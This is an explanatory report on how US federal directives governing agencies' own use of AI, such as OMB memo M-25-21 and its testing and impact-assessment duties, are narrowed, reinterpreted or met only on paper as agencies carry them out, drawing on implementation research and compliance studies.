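# How federal AI safety directives change or disappear as agencies carry them out

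## The federal directives on agency use of AI and who must carry them out

The United States government controls its own use of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through directives to its agencies. Congress passes statutes, the President signs executive orders, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out government-wide policy, writes memos that turn those statutes and orders into tasks with deadlines. These directives cover the AI that an agency builds or buys, such as a model that flags suspicious benefit claims or one that matches faces for federal investigators. They do not regulate the companies that sell AI to the public. Broadly, agencies must list their uses of AI, test and assess the ones that could do serious harm, and stop any of those that fall short.

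A directive of this kind passes through several offices before it affects a running system. Agencies may apply it more narrowly or later than its text requires, or never put it into practice, and occasionally they apply it more strictly.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memos for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It counted 94 current government-wide requirements, of which 51 apply to agencies in general and 15 to OMB. Many concern research funding or staff training. The requirements on safe use inside agencies come from a shorter list of documents.

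### The instruments and who can withdraw them

| Date | Instrument | What it added for agencies' own use of AI | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 3, 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | Principles for trustworthy use; a yearly inventory of AI uses | A President |
| Dec 27, 2020 | AI in Government Act | OMB must issue a memo on agency AI and keep updating it; agencies must publish plans to follow it | Congress |
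| Dec 23, 2022 | Advancing American AI Act | The inventory becomes a statutory duty; OMB must find a way to align AI contracts with its guidance | Congress |
| Oct 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | More than 100 tasks, including a Chief AI Officer in each agency | President Trump revoked it on Jan 20, 2025 |
| Mar 28, 2024 | OMB memo M-24-10 | Minimum safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | OMB replaced it on Apr 3, 2025 |
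| Jan 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Told OMB to revise M-24-10 and its companion on purchasing | A President |
| Apr 3, 2025 | OMB memo M-25-21 | Minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI | OMB |
| Apr 3, 2025 | OMB memo M-25-22 | Rules for buying AI | OMB |

Only two of the eight directives are statutes, and both appear as notes in the U.S. Code title *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. The AI in Government Act gave OMB 270 days to issue a memo that would inform agency policies, recommend ways to remove barriers to AI, and identify best practices against discrimination. OMB must update the memo every two years for ten years, and each agency has 180 days after every version to publish a plan for following it.

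Neither of the two acts requires agencies in general to test a model before using it or to switch off one that fails. The closest requirement is a risk evaluation for four pilot projects under the 2022 act. The general duties come from an OMB memo, and OMB can drop them from the next one, but it cannot lawfully leave agencies with no memo at all. The memo must be updated on a schedule regardless of who is in office, and GAO puts the next deadline at April 3, 2027.

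The requirement to inventory AI uses has a firmer legal basis. According to FedScoop, it began with an executive order in the last days of the first Trump administration, Congress then put it into statute, and the second Trump administration kept its main features. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* based the duty on both the 2022 act and Executive Order 14110. The order was revoked in January 2025, but the act remained in force, so the duty continued. Congress told OMB to require inventories for only five years, so the statutory duty ends in early 2028, and the provision on contracts lapses in December 2027.

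Neither act creates the post of Chief AI Officer. Executive Order 14110 introduced it, and the post outlived that order because OMB chose to include it in M-25-21. M-24-10, which was issued under the order, remained in place for about ten weeks after the order was revoked. The White House (2025) presented the two replacement memos as a way to remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions while supporting an American AI market.

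In December 2025, OMB issued another memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which sets new terms for contracts to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's Director decides otherwise.

### Who has to do what

The memo now in force, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), divides the work among many parties. OMB provides templates for the agencies' plans, tells agencies what to report and chairs a council of Chief AI Officers. It can ask to see an agency's decisions, but it does not approve individual systems before agencies start using them.

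The Chief AI Officer (CAIO) is the central figure in each agency. The CAIO keeps the inventory, sets up the process for deciding which uses need safeguards, tracks those uses and oversees compliance. The same person must also promote AI across the agency. A White House fact sheet from April 2025, quoted by MeriTalk, emphasized promotion over oversight, describing CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy."

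The 24 largest agencies, which the Chief Financial Officers Act covers, must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary chairs it, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and its members include the agency's lawyers and its privacy, civil rights, security and budget officials. The board gives officials who aren't responsible for delivering a project a place to object to it.

Most of the work falls to the program office, the unit that pays benefits or inspects plants, for example. OMB tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risk of an AI use, and encourages agencies to choose officials who are responsible for the mission outcome. This makes some sense because those officials know the work and will bear the consequences of a failure. But they also usually want the system running, often soon.

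Vendors supply many of the systems, and the memo does not bind them. Only a contract can.

GAO can examine an agency from outside and publish what it finds, but it cannot make anyone act. In December 2023 it issued 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of those agencies to fix their inventories. GAO reported that by July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of the 35. OMB declined to meet the auditors for the 2025 study and did not respond to their request for comments on the draft.

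Inspectors general are independent auditors who work inside agencies, close to the AI systems, and also report to Congress. Their role in AI oversight is loosely defined. Under M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agencies were to consider giving them a seat on the governance board, but M-25-21 has no such provision. Congress was more specific in 2022, when it told the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security to determine what training the office needed to audit AI.

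### The seven minimum practices

The heaviest duties in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI, meaning roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For each such use OMB requires seven things:

1. Test the system before deployment against the results expected in the real world, and prepare a plan for its risks.
2. Write an impact assessment before deployment. It covers the purpose, the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It also needs comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.
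3. Keep monitoring the system in use for falling performance, security problems and harm to people's rights.
4. Train the staff who operate it, on that particular system.
5. Keep people in a position to oversee it and step in, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give those it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal.
7. Let users and the public send feedback, and use it.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they were meeting these requirements. If a high-impact use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" the AI function. The memo allows for waivers and small pilots, and each agency judges its own compliance. OMB notes that the memo creates no rights for the public, so it gives a person harmed by an untested system little basis for a lawsuit.

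M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category for systems used in intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. Intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices for any of their AI, though OMB encourages them to. Separate policies, including a presidential memo of June 2026, govern these areas. According to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the memo calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to guard advanced models against foreign adversaries.

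Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless its purpose is to develop a particular application for agency use. Software that only follows rules written by people is exempt too, because OMB does not count it as AI.

The Defense Department's payroll or personnel software is not normally a national security system, so the minimum practices apply to high-impact AI in such software. But Congress exempted the department from the AI inventory, and the department does not publish one. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), it must still publish a summary of each waiver it grants. An outsider could therefore learn that the department had excused a system from testing, but would have no list of the systems it was supposed to test.

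### One requirement, from memo to running system

OMB softened four of the seven practices with phrases such as "where feasible" or "when appropriate." The duty to test before deployment has no such qualifier, so it ought to travel well. Suppose that a benefits agency wants to buy a model that flags claims for possible fraud. (The agency is invented, but fraud detection is on OMB's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact.)

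The OMB memo states the testing duty in one sentence. It sets no accuracy threshold or sample size and does not name who should run the test. This is defensible because a fraud model and a medical device need different tests, but it gives everyone who carries out the directive a say in what counts as testing.

When OMB turned the memo into a reporting form for agencies' AI inventories, it reduced testing to one multiple-choice item, where agencies say whether they have conducted pre-deployment testing for the use case. The form has a separate free-text field for describing any data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate the model, but no field for how the agency ran the test or what it found, so the form cannot show whether the test was any good. The testing question also applies only to high-impact uses that are already fully deployed. The agency does not have to answer it while the fraud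 model is still in development, when it would be easiest to stop the model over a bad result.

**Agency policy.** The agency had until September 30, 2025 to publish its compliance plan and until the end of that year to bring its internal policies into line. The CAIO's staff decide what evidence of testing a program office must produce and who reviews it. They also set up the process for deciding whether the fraud model is high-impact. If it is judged not to be, the duty to test does not apply.

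Sometimes another agency adds its own interpretation at this point. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets policy for the federal workforce, sent out a memo on AI in hiring. The agency advised that tools that help evaluate applicants probably fall outside the category that needs extra safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). However, hiring and pre-employment screening are both on OMB's presumed high-impact list.

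The program office now has to test the model. For the fraud model, that might mean running it on old claims with known outcomes and checking how many honest claimants it would have flagged. The program office chooses the claims and decides what error rate is acceptable. The independent reviewer joins at the next practice, the impact assessment, and may never see the raw results. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments, but M-25-21 does not require that official to resolve them before signing.

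When an agency buys an AI model, it may have no access to the code or training data. OMB requires the agency to test the model another way in that case. The agency can query the service and observe the outputs, or it can give its evaluation data to the vendor, which then tests its own product and reports the results.

How much more the agency can demand depends on what its contracting officer negotiated, perhaps years earlier. The 2022 act required OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with its guidance, and OMB's 2025 purchasing memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), cites that provision. M-25-21 itself only encourages agencies, "where practicable", to keep testing what they have bought in real-world conditions and to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data.

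If the vendor later updates the model, the agency will be running a version that the original test didn't cover. The third practice, monitoring, is meant to catch such changes, but the program office may need the vendor to tell it about them.

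## What implementation research says about how directives change

In the fraud example, somebody could change the testing duty at every stage between OMB's memo and the running model. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied what happens between a decision and its effects, in a field called implementation research. Their cases are mostly about jobs, schools and pollution, so the theories need some adjustment to fit AI. But they explain how a rule can change as it is carried out, even when nobody openly opposes it.

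### The arithmetic of agreement

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973) made the subject famous. It follows a US Economic Development Administration project in Oakland, California, that was supposed to create permanent jobs for minority workers. The agency would fund a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire. As O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland*, the money was available, local officials seemed willing and there was hardly any conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened.

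Pressman and Wildavsky wrote that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character." Too many people had to give their approval and then stand by it. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decisions that needed 70 separate agreements. Each agreement was a clearance point, a step at which another person or office must agree before a directive can advance.

If *n* agreements are independent and each has probability *p*, the chance of getting all of them is *pⁿ*. With 70 agreements at 95% each, that is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%.

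| Chance of agreement at each clearance point | Chance of getting all 70 | Number of clearance points at which the joint chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 4 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 99% | 49% | 69 |

Even with near-perfect goodwill at every desk, the project has about the odds of a coin toss.

The formula assumes that each agreement is independent of the others. Elinor Bowen objected in 1982 that officials deal with each other repeatedly. Hill and Hupe (2025) argue in *Implementing Public Policy* that this makes game theory a better tool than probability theory, and cooperation much more likely. For example, an official who blocks a colleague's project today may need that colleague's signature next month.

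Bowen also described how people can get past refusals. They can ask again. If every office that refuses gets one more request, with the same 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of getting all 70 agreements rises from 3% to 84%. They can also bundle the agreements into packages. If there are ten packages, each with a 95% chance of approval, all ten get through 60% of the time. They can win over a few offices early and let the others follow, or cut the plan down until people stop objecting to it.

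Scaling back a directive's requirements is the change that matters most for federal AI rules. A directive can get every approval it needs because its requirements were cut along the way, and anyone who only counts completed directives will record it as a success.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the model and found no empirical basis for its probabilities. Alexander also concluded that the paradox depends on its assumptions and that the model fits only one special case of implementation. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards. So the 3% shouldn't be taken as a forecast for any program, but small, innocent shortfalls still multiply. If a directive passes through five offices and each preserves 90% of its content, about 59% is left at the end. Nobody has measured such percentages for AI rules, or quite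 knows how to.

Delay also affects an AI safeguard differently from an airport hangar. In Oakland, nobody built anything without an agreement. But when an agency can't agree on how to test a model that is already in use, the model may keep running without the safeguard, unless somebody enforces the rule that untested systems must stop.

### The view from the top and the view from the front line

One group of researchers, the "top-down" school, starts with a decision and asks how far officials carried it out. In Donald Van Meter and Carl Van Horn's article *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), implementation begins only after a prior decision has set the goals and legislators have passed the law and committed the funds. Van Meter and Van Horn also split an official's response into understanding, acceptance and intensity, as Hill and Hupe recount. This split is useful in practice because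 a program manager who has misread the definition of high-impact AI needs an explanation, while one who understands the definition but rejects it needs direction from a superior.

Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian boiled a long list of variables down to six conditions for putting a law's objectives into effect:

1. The objectives are clear and consistent.
2. The policy rests on a sound theory of what causes the problem, and officials have power over those causes.
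3. The law structures the process to favor compliance, with few points at which someone can block it, suitable sanctions and incentives, and a sympathetic agency in charge.
4. The officials are committed and skillful.
5. Interest groups, legislators and the executive keep supporting the policy.
6. Social and economic changes do not undermine its support or its causal theory.

Drafters can work on the objectives, the causal theory and the legal structure. The rest depends largely on what happens after they have finished.

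Sabatier (1986), in *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research*, reviewed how well this checklist had worked in 24 cases, from American air pollution law to the British Open University. Sabatier had co-written the checklist and called the evaluation "not entirely disinterested", although other people had chosen most of the cases. Support from the implementing agency probably mattered most consistently. Legal structure mattered too. California's coastal commissions, for example, had all the authority they needed to protect scenic views and did well at it, but they did worse at giving the public access to beaches, which required the cooperation of at least six other agencies.

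Very few programs had clear and consistent objectives, even after a decade, and Sabatier called the emphasis on them a mistake. It is therefore normal for an OMB memo to combine faster AI adoption with safeguards, and the combination doesn't mean the safeguards will fail.

The size of the change also matters. Sabatier cites research on European universities which found that ambitious reforms had the best prospects if they left most of the system alone. Very small reforms didn't interest anyone enough to get them done, and reforms of the whole system provoked too much resistance. This differs from Van Meter and Van Horn's prediction that small changes with wide agreement would succeed most often.

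Eugene Bardach, another top-down writer, doubted that good drafting could ever be enough. Hill and Hupe describe Bardach's favorite example, the California legislator Frank Lanterman, who devoted the last part of his political career to one mental health reform. Lanterman removed practical obstacles, influenced appointments and promoted further legislation where the first law fell short. Bardach describes implementation as a series of political games in which anyone who wants to achieve the original goal has to stay involved.

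The "bottom-up" school starts with the people who do the work. Michael Lipsky called teachers, police officers and welfare workers "street-level bureaucrats" and argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out." Hill and Hupe think it is wrong to read this as a complaint about disobedient staff. The workers Lipsky describes often start out wanting to serve people well, but they have too many cases and too little time, so they develop shortcuts to get through the day. Tighter control from above adds to the pressure and can make the shortcuts worse.

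Lipsky's theory closely fits the AI rules on human oversight. A claims examiner who must review every flag from the fraud model, with 80 files waiting, may come to approve the flags without checking them. The agency would then have very little human oversight in practice, even though its policy requires it. The theory fits the headquarters staff who fill in an inventory less well because they rarely meet the public, but they too have more entries than they have time to investigate.

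Richard Elmore's backward mapping turns the bottom-up view into a method for designing policy. The designer starts with the specific behavior that needs to change at the point of delivery. For the fraud model, this might be an examiner stopping an honest person's payment because the model wrongly flagged it. The designer then asks who can most directly affect that behavior and what they would need, perhaps a second look at the file or the authority to override the model. The designer repeats these questions one level up at a time, and decides what a rule from Washington should contain only at the end. A drafter who works down from the memo is more likely to begin with the document that OMB wants to receive.

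Bottom-up research also guards against giving a directive too much credit. Sabatier cites a Dutch study by Kenneth Hanf, which found that energy policies and fuel prices affected companies' pollution control more than the government's pollution programs did. An agency might likewise shut down an AI system because the contract ran out. If the shutdown comes in the same month as an OMB deadline, the OMB memo will look more effective than it was.

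Sabatier replied that researchers who start from front-line staff take too much for granted, because other people set the conditions in which those staff make their choices. A researcher who interviewed California's coastal officials would have found them sympathetic to environmental protection, but might never have learned that the law's drafters had divided up the power to appoint officials so that sympathetic people would be chosen. Similarly, in an AI program, other people set the examiner's caseload and the contract's terms.

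Sabatier's practical rule was that the top-down approach works better for judging the average result of one dominant program, and the bottom-up approach for explaining why results differ between places. Federal AI policy raises both questions because OMB's memo sets the same seven practices for the agencies it covers, but the people who carry them out work under very different conditions.

### Ambiguity and conflict

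In 1995 Richard Matland tried to reconcile the two schools by asking what kind of policy each one describes. His model sorts policies by ambiguity (how unclear the goals or means are) and conflict (how much the people involved disagree about them). This gives four types, and requirements from the federal AI memos can illustrate each one.

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | *Administrative*: publish a compliance plan by September 30, 2025 | *Political*: stop a high-impact use that does not comply by April 3, 2026 |
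| **High ambiguity** | *Experimental*: test a model before deployment | *Symbolic*: decide whether a use is high-impact |

Publishing a compliance plan mostly takes staff time. Everybody knows what it means, and few people would fight over it. The top-down advice to give someone the job, the resources and a deadline works well in this cell.

An instruction to stop using an AI system is also clear, but the program office may depend on that system. When a directive is clear but the conflict over it is bitter, political power decides the outcome, according to Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016), who apply Matland's model to Greek universities in *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail*. More explanatory guidance from OMB would not help much, because nobody is confused about what the directive requires.

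Few officials object to testing itself, but they may not know what a good test of a fraud model looks like, and the memo leaves them to decide. Results in the experimental cell depend heavily on local conditions, such as whether the office employs someone who has tested a model before. Agencies will test in different ways, which is tolerable if they learn from one another.

Whether a use counts as high-impact is both unclear and contested. Officials can disagree about what makes an output a "principal basis" for a decision, and the answer determines whether the program office has months of extra work. Zahariadis and Exadaktylos say that when a policy is both unclear and contested, the strength of local coalitions shapes the outcome. For an AI system, the program office and its vendor could form one coalition, and the civil rights and privacy officials another.

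These placements are judgments and can change. Testing becomes political once a test could delay a launch the agency's head has announced. Reducing ambiguity can also cause conflict, because vague wording sometimes lets people who disagree sign the same document.

In a later essay on higher education policy, Sabatier wrote that implementation theory had "essentially ground to a halt in the late 1980s" and that attempts to revive it, including Matland's, did not appear to have succeeded. Sabatier was by then promoting a different framework, so this is a rival's judgment. Still, Matland's grid is better at sorting requirements than at predicting what will happen to them. Earlier researchers had hoped to find a policy's weak points before anyone tried to carry it out. In *Toward a Theory of Policy Implementation* (1979), Montjoy and O'Toole argued that some problems may be predictable from the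 policy itself, but that the theory needed to predict them did not yet exist.

### Why organizations adopt forms without substance

An agency can complete an impact assessment for every AI system and still know little about how those systems affect people. Sociologists can explain this without assuming bad faith or overworked frontline staff.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many of their offices and procedures because outsiders see them as signs of a proper organization. These offices and procedures bring legitimacy, which brings money and protection from criticism, but they don't necessarily improve the work and sometimes get in its way. The organization then keeps the formal structure for outsiders to see while daily work follows other rules, a separation Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It also tends to avoid close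 inspection, which would expose the gap, and to count whatever is easy to count. A hospital can report how many patients it treated rather than how many it cured, and an AI office can report how many assessments it completed.

A weakness of the argument is that almost any gap between form and practice seems to confirm it. An agency may produce a thin assessment to protect its image or because it had only one analyst and two weeks, and the document would look the same either way. To distinguish the two explanations, someone has to see how the agency behaves when it has enough time and staff, or whether it resists when an outsider asks for the underlying test.

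Lauren Edelman's research on American civil rights law, from the 1990s onward, showed how compliance measures that are partly or wholly for show can change the law itself. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. They responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to one another as what the law required. Over time, judges began to treat these measures as evidence that an employer was fair, often without looking closely at whether they worked, so employers helped define what the law required of them.

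Courts play a smaller role in the AI case because OMB's memo creates no rights for the public. OMB's staff and the auditors are the ones who could accept a form as proof of compliance. If most agencies answered "yes" to the testing question based on a vendor's two-page summary, an auditor who asked around about what counts as adequate testing would conclude that such a summary is enough.

These formal structures can still be useful. A grievance office needs staff, and some of the people it hires will take the job seriously and start to push for change. The same could happen with an AI governance board that an agency set up only because OMB told it to.

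### Six outcomes for a requirement

The theories describe pressures on a directive. To determine what happened to a directive, it helps to take a single requirement, as it applies to one agency or one AI use case on a given date, and compare what the agency did with the text then in force. Some bottom-up writers reject this comparison because they think people continue to make policy while carrying it out. Sabatier's reply, that without a fixed decision there is nothing to evaluate, seems right. Departures from the text fall into six categories, and more than one can apply to the same requirement. The categories cover only what happened to the requirement, not whether it would have made anyone safer.

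**Not carried out** means that the requirement applied to the agency and was due, but the agency neither met it nor reported meeting it. The label does not apply to an agency that dropped a task due in March 2025 under Executive Order 14110, because the order was no longer in force by then. If a statute separately imposes the same task, however, the agency must still do it.

**Narrowed** means that the agency applies the requirement to fewer systems, people or stages than the text covers, without reinterpreting the text. An agency that tests its new models but not its old ones has narrowed the testing duty. OMB's inventory form is harder to classify because it skips the testing question for systems still in development. This narrows what agencies report, but the duty to test before deployment narrows only if an agency treats the form as the whole rule and stops asking for tests during development.

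A requirement is **reinterpreted** when someone gives a term in its text a meaning that changes what it demands or where it applies. The Office of Personnel Management's advice that many hiring tools probably fall outside the high-impact category is a hard case. It counts here as reinterpretation because it relies on a reading of the definition, although it resembles narrowing in that fewer systems face the safeguards. The distinction affects how OMB can respond. OMB can tell an agency to include models it forgot, but it has to address an agency's interpretation of the definition on the merits, since that interpretation might be correct.

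**Met on paper**, or paper compliance, means that the agency produced the required document or answer without doing the activity it is meant to record. A signed but blank assessment is a clear example. Suppose the program office ran the fraud model on 50 old claims, all of them obvious frauds, and reported this as a test. The sample included no honest claimants, so the test could not have shown whether the model would wrongly accuse one. In this report, a test counts as paper compliance if it could not have found the problem it was supposed to look for, but not if it was merely weak, since OMB set no minimum standard.

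**Avoided** means that the agency changes a system, its label or its status so that the requirement no longer applies, while the risk stays about the same. For example, it might keep a model in a "pilot" for years. A waiver is not in itself avoidance, because the memo provides for it and the CAIO must put it in writing. A redesign in which the model only recommends and an examiner decides is harder to classify. It reduces the risk if the examiner really does decide, and the safeguards may then rightly fall away. But if the examiner accepts nearly every recommendation because 80 files are waiting, the agency has changed who signs the decision and left the risk about the same. Both systems would have the same description in an inventory, so telling them apart would require at least records of how often examiners disagree with the model.

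**Made stricter** means that the agency demands more than the text does, for instance by covering more systems, setting a higher standard or imposing an earlier date. If an agency requires an impact assessment for every AI use, high-impact or not, but cuts the assessment to a single page, it has made the requirement stricter in reach and weaker in content. Each change needs its own entry, because a single verdict would hide both.

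### Telling adaptation from loss

Some departures from a directive's text are good ideas, as Wildavsky came to think. "Implementation as Evolution", a chapter he wrote with Giandomenico Majone that appears in a later edition of *Implementation*, treats carrying out a policy as a way of finding out what the policy should be. OMB cannot foresee every system in every agency, and an official who strictly follows a rule that fits badly may do harm.

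Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn, by contrast, defended top-down control because the people who make policy are democratically elected, while the program managers who carry it out are not. This argument is strongest when an agency departs from a statute. It is weaker for an OMB memo, because the officials who write it are also unelected, though they answer to an elected President.

After abandoning the demand for clear objectives, Sabatier proposed judging a program by an "acceptability space", which sets a range of acceptable results for each thing the program is supposed to achieve. The program is satisfactory if its results fall within every range. Norway's regional colleges, for example, had to serve local students and local research while also meeting national academic standards. After ten years they were satisfactory at everything, though excellent at very little, so they counted as a success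 by this standard.

The same idea can be turned into a test for a single departure. It counts as adaptation if it meets four conditions:

1. It still achieves an acceptable minimum of everything the requirement was there to achieve.
2. The reason for it lies in the system or the people affected, and would not apply equally well to any rule the office found inconvenient.
3. Someone who does not need the system to launch agreed to it, knowing what the agency was giving up.
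4. The agency wrote it down at the time, so that others can check it and reverse it.

A departure that doesn't meet the minimum is a loss, however good the reason for it. A departure that meets the minimum but fails another condition may have turned out well, but nobody should rely on that happening again.

Measuring only whether an agency follows a directive's text can misjudge how well it serves the directive's purpose. For example, the independent review in the impact assessment must come from inside the agency, but at a small agency the only person who understands the model may be the one who built it. If the agency borrows a specialist from another department, with the CAIO's written approval, it violates the text but gets a better review. If it instead has a colleague who knows nothing about models sign after ten minutes, it complies with the text without getting a meaningful review.

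The test also applies to stricter rules. An agency that forbids a translation tool until it has passed a year of trials may protect people from mistranslation, or it may leave them with no translation.

The hardest part is setting the minimum. M-25-21 doesn't specify how many wrongly flagged claimants are acceptable in exchange for a faster payment system, so two reasonable officials could set different minimums and reach opposite verdicts on the same departure. The evidence is also limited, because an inventory may show that an agency decided a use was not high-impact but often doesn't show who agreed or why. In those cases, an outsider can tell that the agency departed from the presumption in OMB's list, but not whether it was right to do so.

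## Requirements that were never carried out, and why

An outsider who finds no AI inventory for an agency can't tell why it is missing. The agency may have ignored the requirement and never compiled one. It may have compiled one and sent it to OMB, but not posted it on its website. Or it may have done nothing wrong, because it uses no AI or because the rule doesn't cover it.

Researchers counting failures will exaggerate the problem if they treat every missing document as non-performance, and will find almost no failures if they give every agency the benefit of the doubt.

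### What researchers could verify in 2022

The first systematic count came from Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. They covered the AI in Government Act, Executive Order 13960 and the earlier Executive Order 13859 (2019), which dealt mostly with AI research and how agencies should regulate private companies' AI. They split each text into separate instructions, such as "shall publish" or "shall consider", and left out one that was not yet due, which gave them 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public records for evidence of whether each had been carried out.

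A task with a deadline counted as implemented if somebody had finished it, even late. A task without a deadline counted if public information strongly suggested that agencies were doing it. The researchers coded a requirement as unknown when public reports were unclear or didn't exist, often because nobody was required to report.

| Source of the requirements | Total | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
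|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The paper's abstract puts the verified share at "fewer than 40 percent", which is generous, since 12 out of 45 is 27%. (The main text gives 11, but the detailed tables add up to 12. The summary table also has the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" the wrong way round.)

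The largest group is the 26 requirements whose status is unknown, so the study can't show that most of the requirements failed. It confirmed only seven failures, all of them requirements with a deadline. Of the 19 requirements without one, the researchers coded 14 as unknown and none as not implemented. They could verify that 27% of the requirements with a deadline were implemented, compared with 26% of those without. In this sample, a deadline made failure easier to see, but there is no sign that it made success more likely. Lawrence and colleagues do report that deadlines helped within the two executive orders, but the government missed all four of the act's deadlines, which cancels out that advantage in the combined figures.

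The researchers then looked at two requirements in more detail. The 2019 order required certain agencies to publish a plan for how they would regulate AI. Of the 41 agencies that probably owed a plan, five had published one and 36 (88%) had not. The total is uncertain because a White House committee was supposed to determine which agencies the order covered, and no list was ever public. The researchers asked a committee member, got no answer, and built their own list from cabinet departments, independent regulators and a few others. Some of the 36 missing plans may therefore belong in the "not applicable" group.

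The five published plans also varied widely. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI and 32 active collections of AI-related information. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of the same template. Readers can't tell from the form whether that was an honest answer or compliance only on paper.

Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 (76%) had no AI inventory. Some may have ignored the rule, but many are tiny and may have had no AI. To separate the two groups, the researchers used *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report by David Engstrom and colleagues that had independently documented AI projects across the government. It identified 49 of the 220 as having used or considered AI, and 23 of those 49 (47%) had published no inventory. One was the Internal Revenue Service. It had published a privacy assessment of its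 machine-learning system for detecting tax refund fraud, but neither it nor its parent, the Treasury Department, had posted an inventory.

The 47% figure is the best estimate of real non-performance in the study, but it is imperfect because some of the AI projects dated from 2019 and may have ended, and a few were only plans.

A search of public records misses anything an agency did but never posted. This is a serious weakness for a duty such as "shall consider", which may leave no public trace. It matters much less for inventories and plans, because agencies were required to publish them. The search also gives every requirement equal weight and doesn't show why a document is missing. GAO, which can ask agencies for internal records, reported in December 2023 that most agencies in its review had developed an inventory, although some were incomplete or inaccurate. GAO looked a year after the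 search and mainly at large agencies, so the two findings are compatible.

Lawrence and colleagues first released their results in December 2022. By July 2023, at least eight more agencies, including the Treasury, had posted an inventory or an explanation. They may have been responding to the publicity or just running late.

### Why the 2024 results looked better

By late 2024 the largest agencies were doing much better, at least on the requirements that researchers could check. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether 266 agencies had appointed a Chief AI Officer, published a plan for complying with M-24-10 and asked Congress for money to do the work. It draws on evidence found up to October 20, 2024, and on anonymous interviews with several Chief AI Officers.

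All 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act had published a compliance plan, 19 of them on time. When 11 other large agencies are included, the rate is 30 out of 35, or 86%. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 12% of agencies that had published AI plans in 2022, but the earlier group included many small regulators. Among Chief Financial Officers Act agencies alone, a fairer comparison, the rate still rose from 5 out of 19 to 24 out of 24.

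The rate was lower among smaller agencies. Only 80 of the 266 had publicly named a chief AI officer, although others may have told OMB without announcing it. It was also somewhat unclear whether a bureau inside a department needed its own.

Many of the plans lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies with a full plan, 37 mentioned an AI governance body, 32 described its goals, and 14 explained how it would achieve them. Agencies also rarely made chief AI officer (CAIO) a separate job. Of the 80 named CAIOs, 71 already had another senior job, often as chief information officer, and only one came from outside government. Some interviewees considered this practical because an insider knows the agency's systems and a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time post, but CAIOs at larger agencies saw the benefits of a dedicated role.

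The budget requests were mostly small. About a third of the agencies mentioned AI in their requests for fiscal year 2025. Outside the Defense Department, which asked for $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, the average request for a chief AI officer's office was $270,000, perhaps enough to pay one or two people. These figures probably understate what agencies spent, because they would have drafted many of the requests before OMB finished M-24-10, and some may have paid for the work from general technology budgets.

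In September 2024, GAO published an even better result, finding that all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it checked from Executive Order 14110 were "fully implemented". Unlike the Stanford researchers, GAO's auditors used internal documents and interviews, so they could see information that agencies hadn't published.

However, GAO chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. The order contained more than 100 requirements, and these 13 were among the easiest to complete and check. Central bodies such as OMB, the Office of Personnel Management and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for other agencies, were responsible for all 13. None of the 13 required an agency to test a model or explain a decision to the public.

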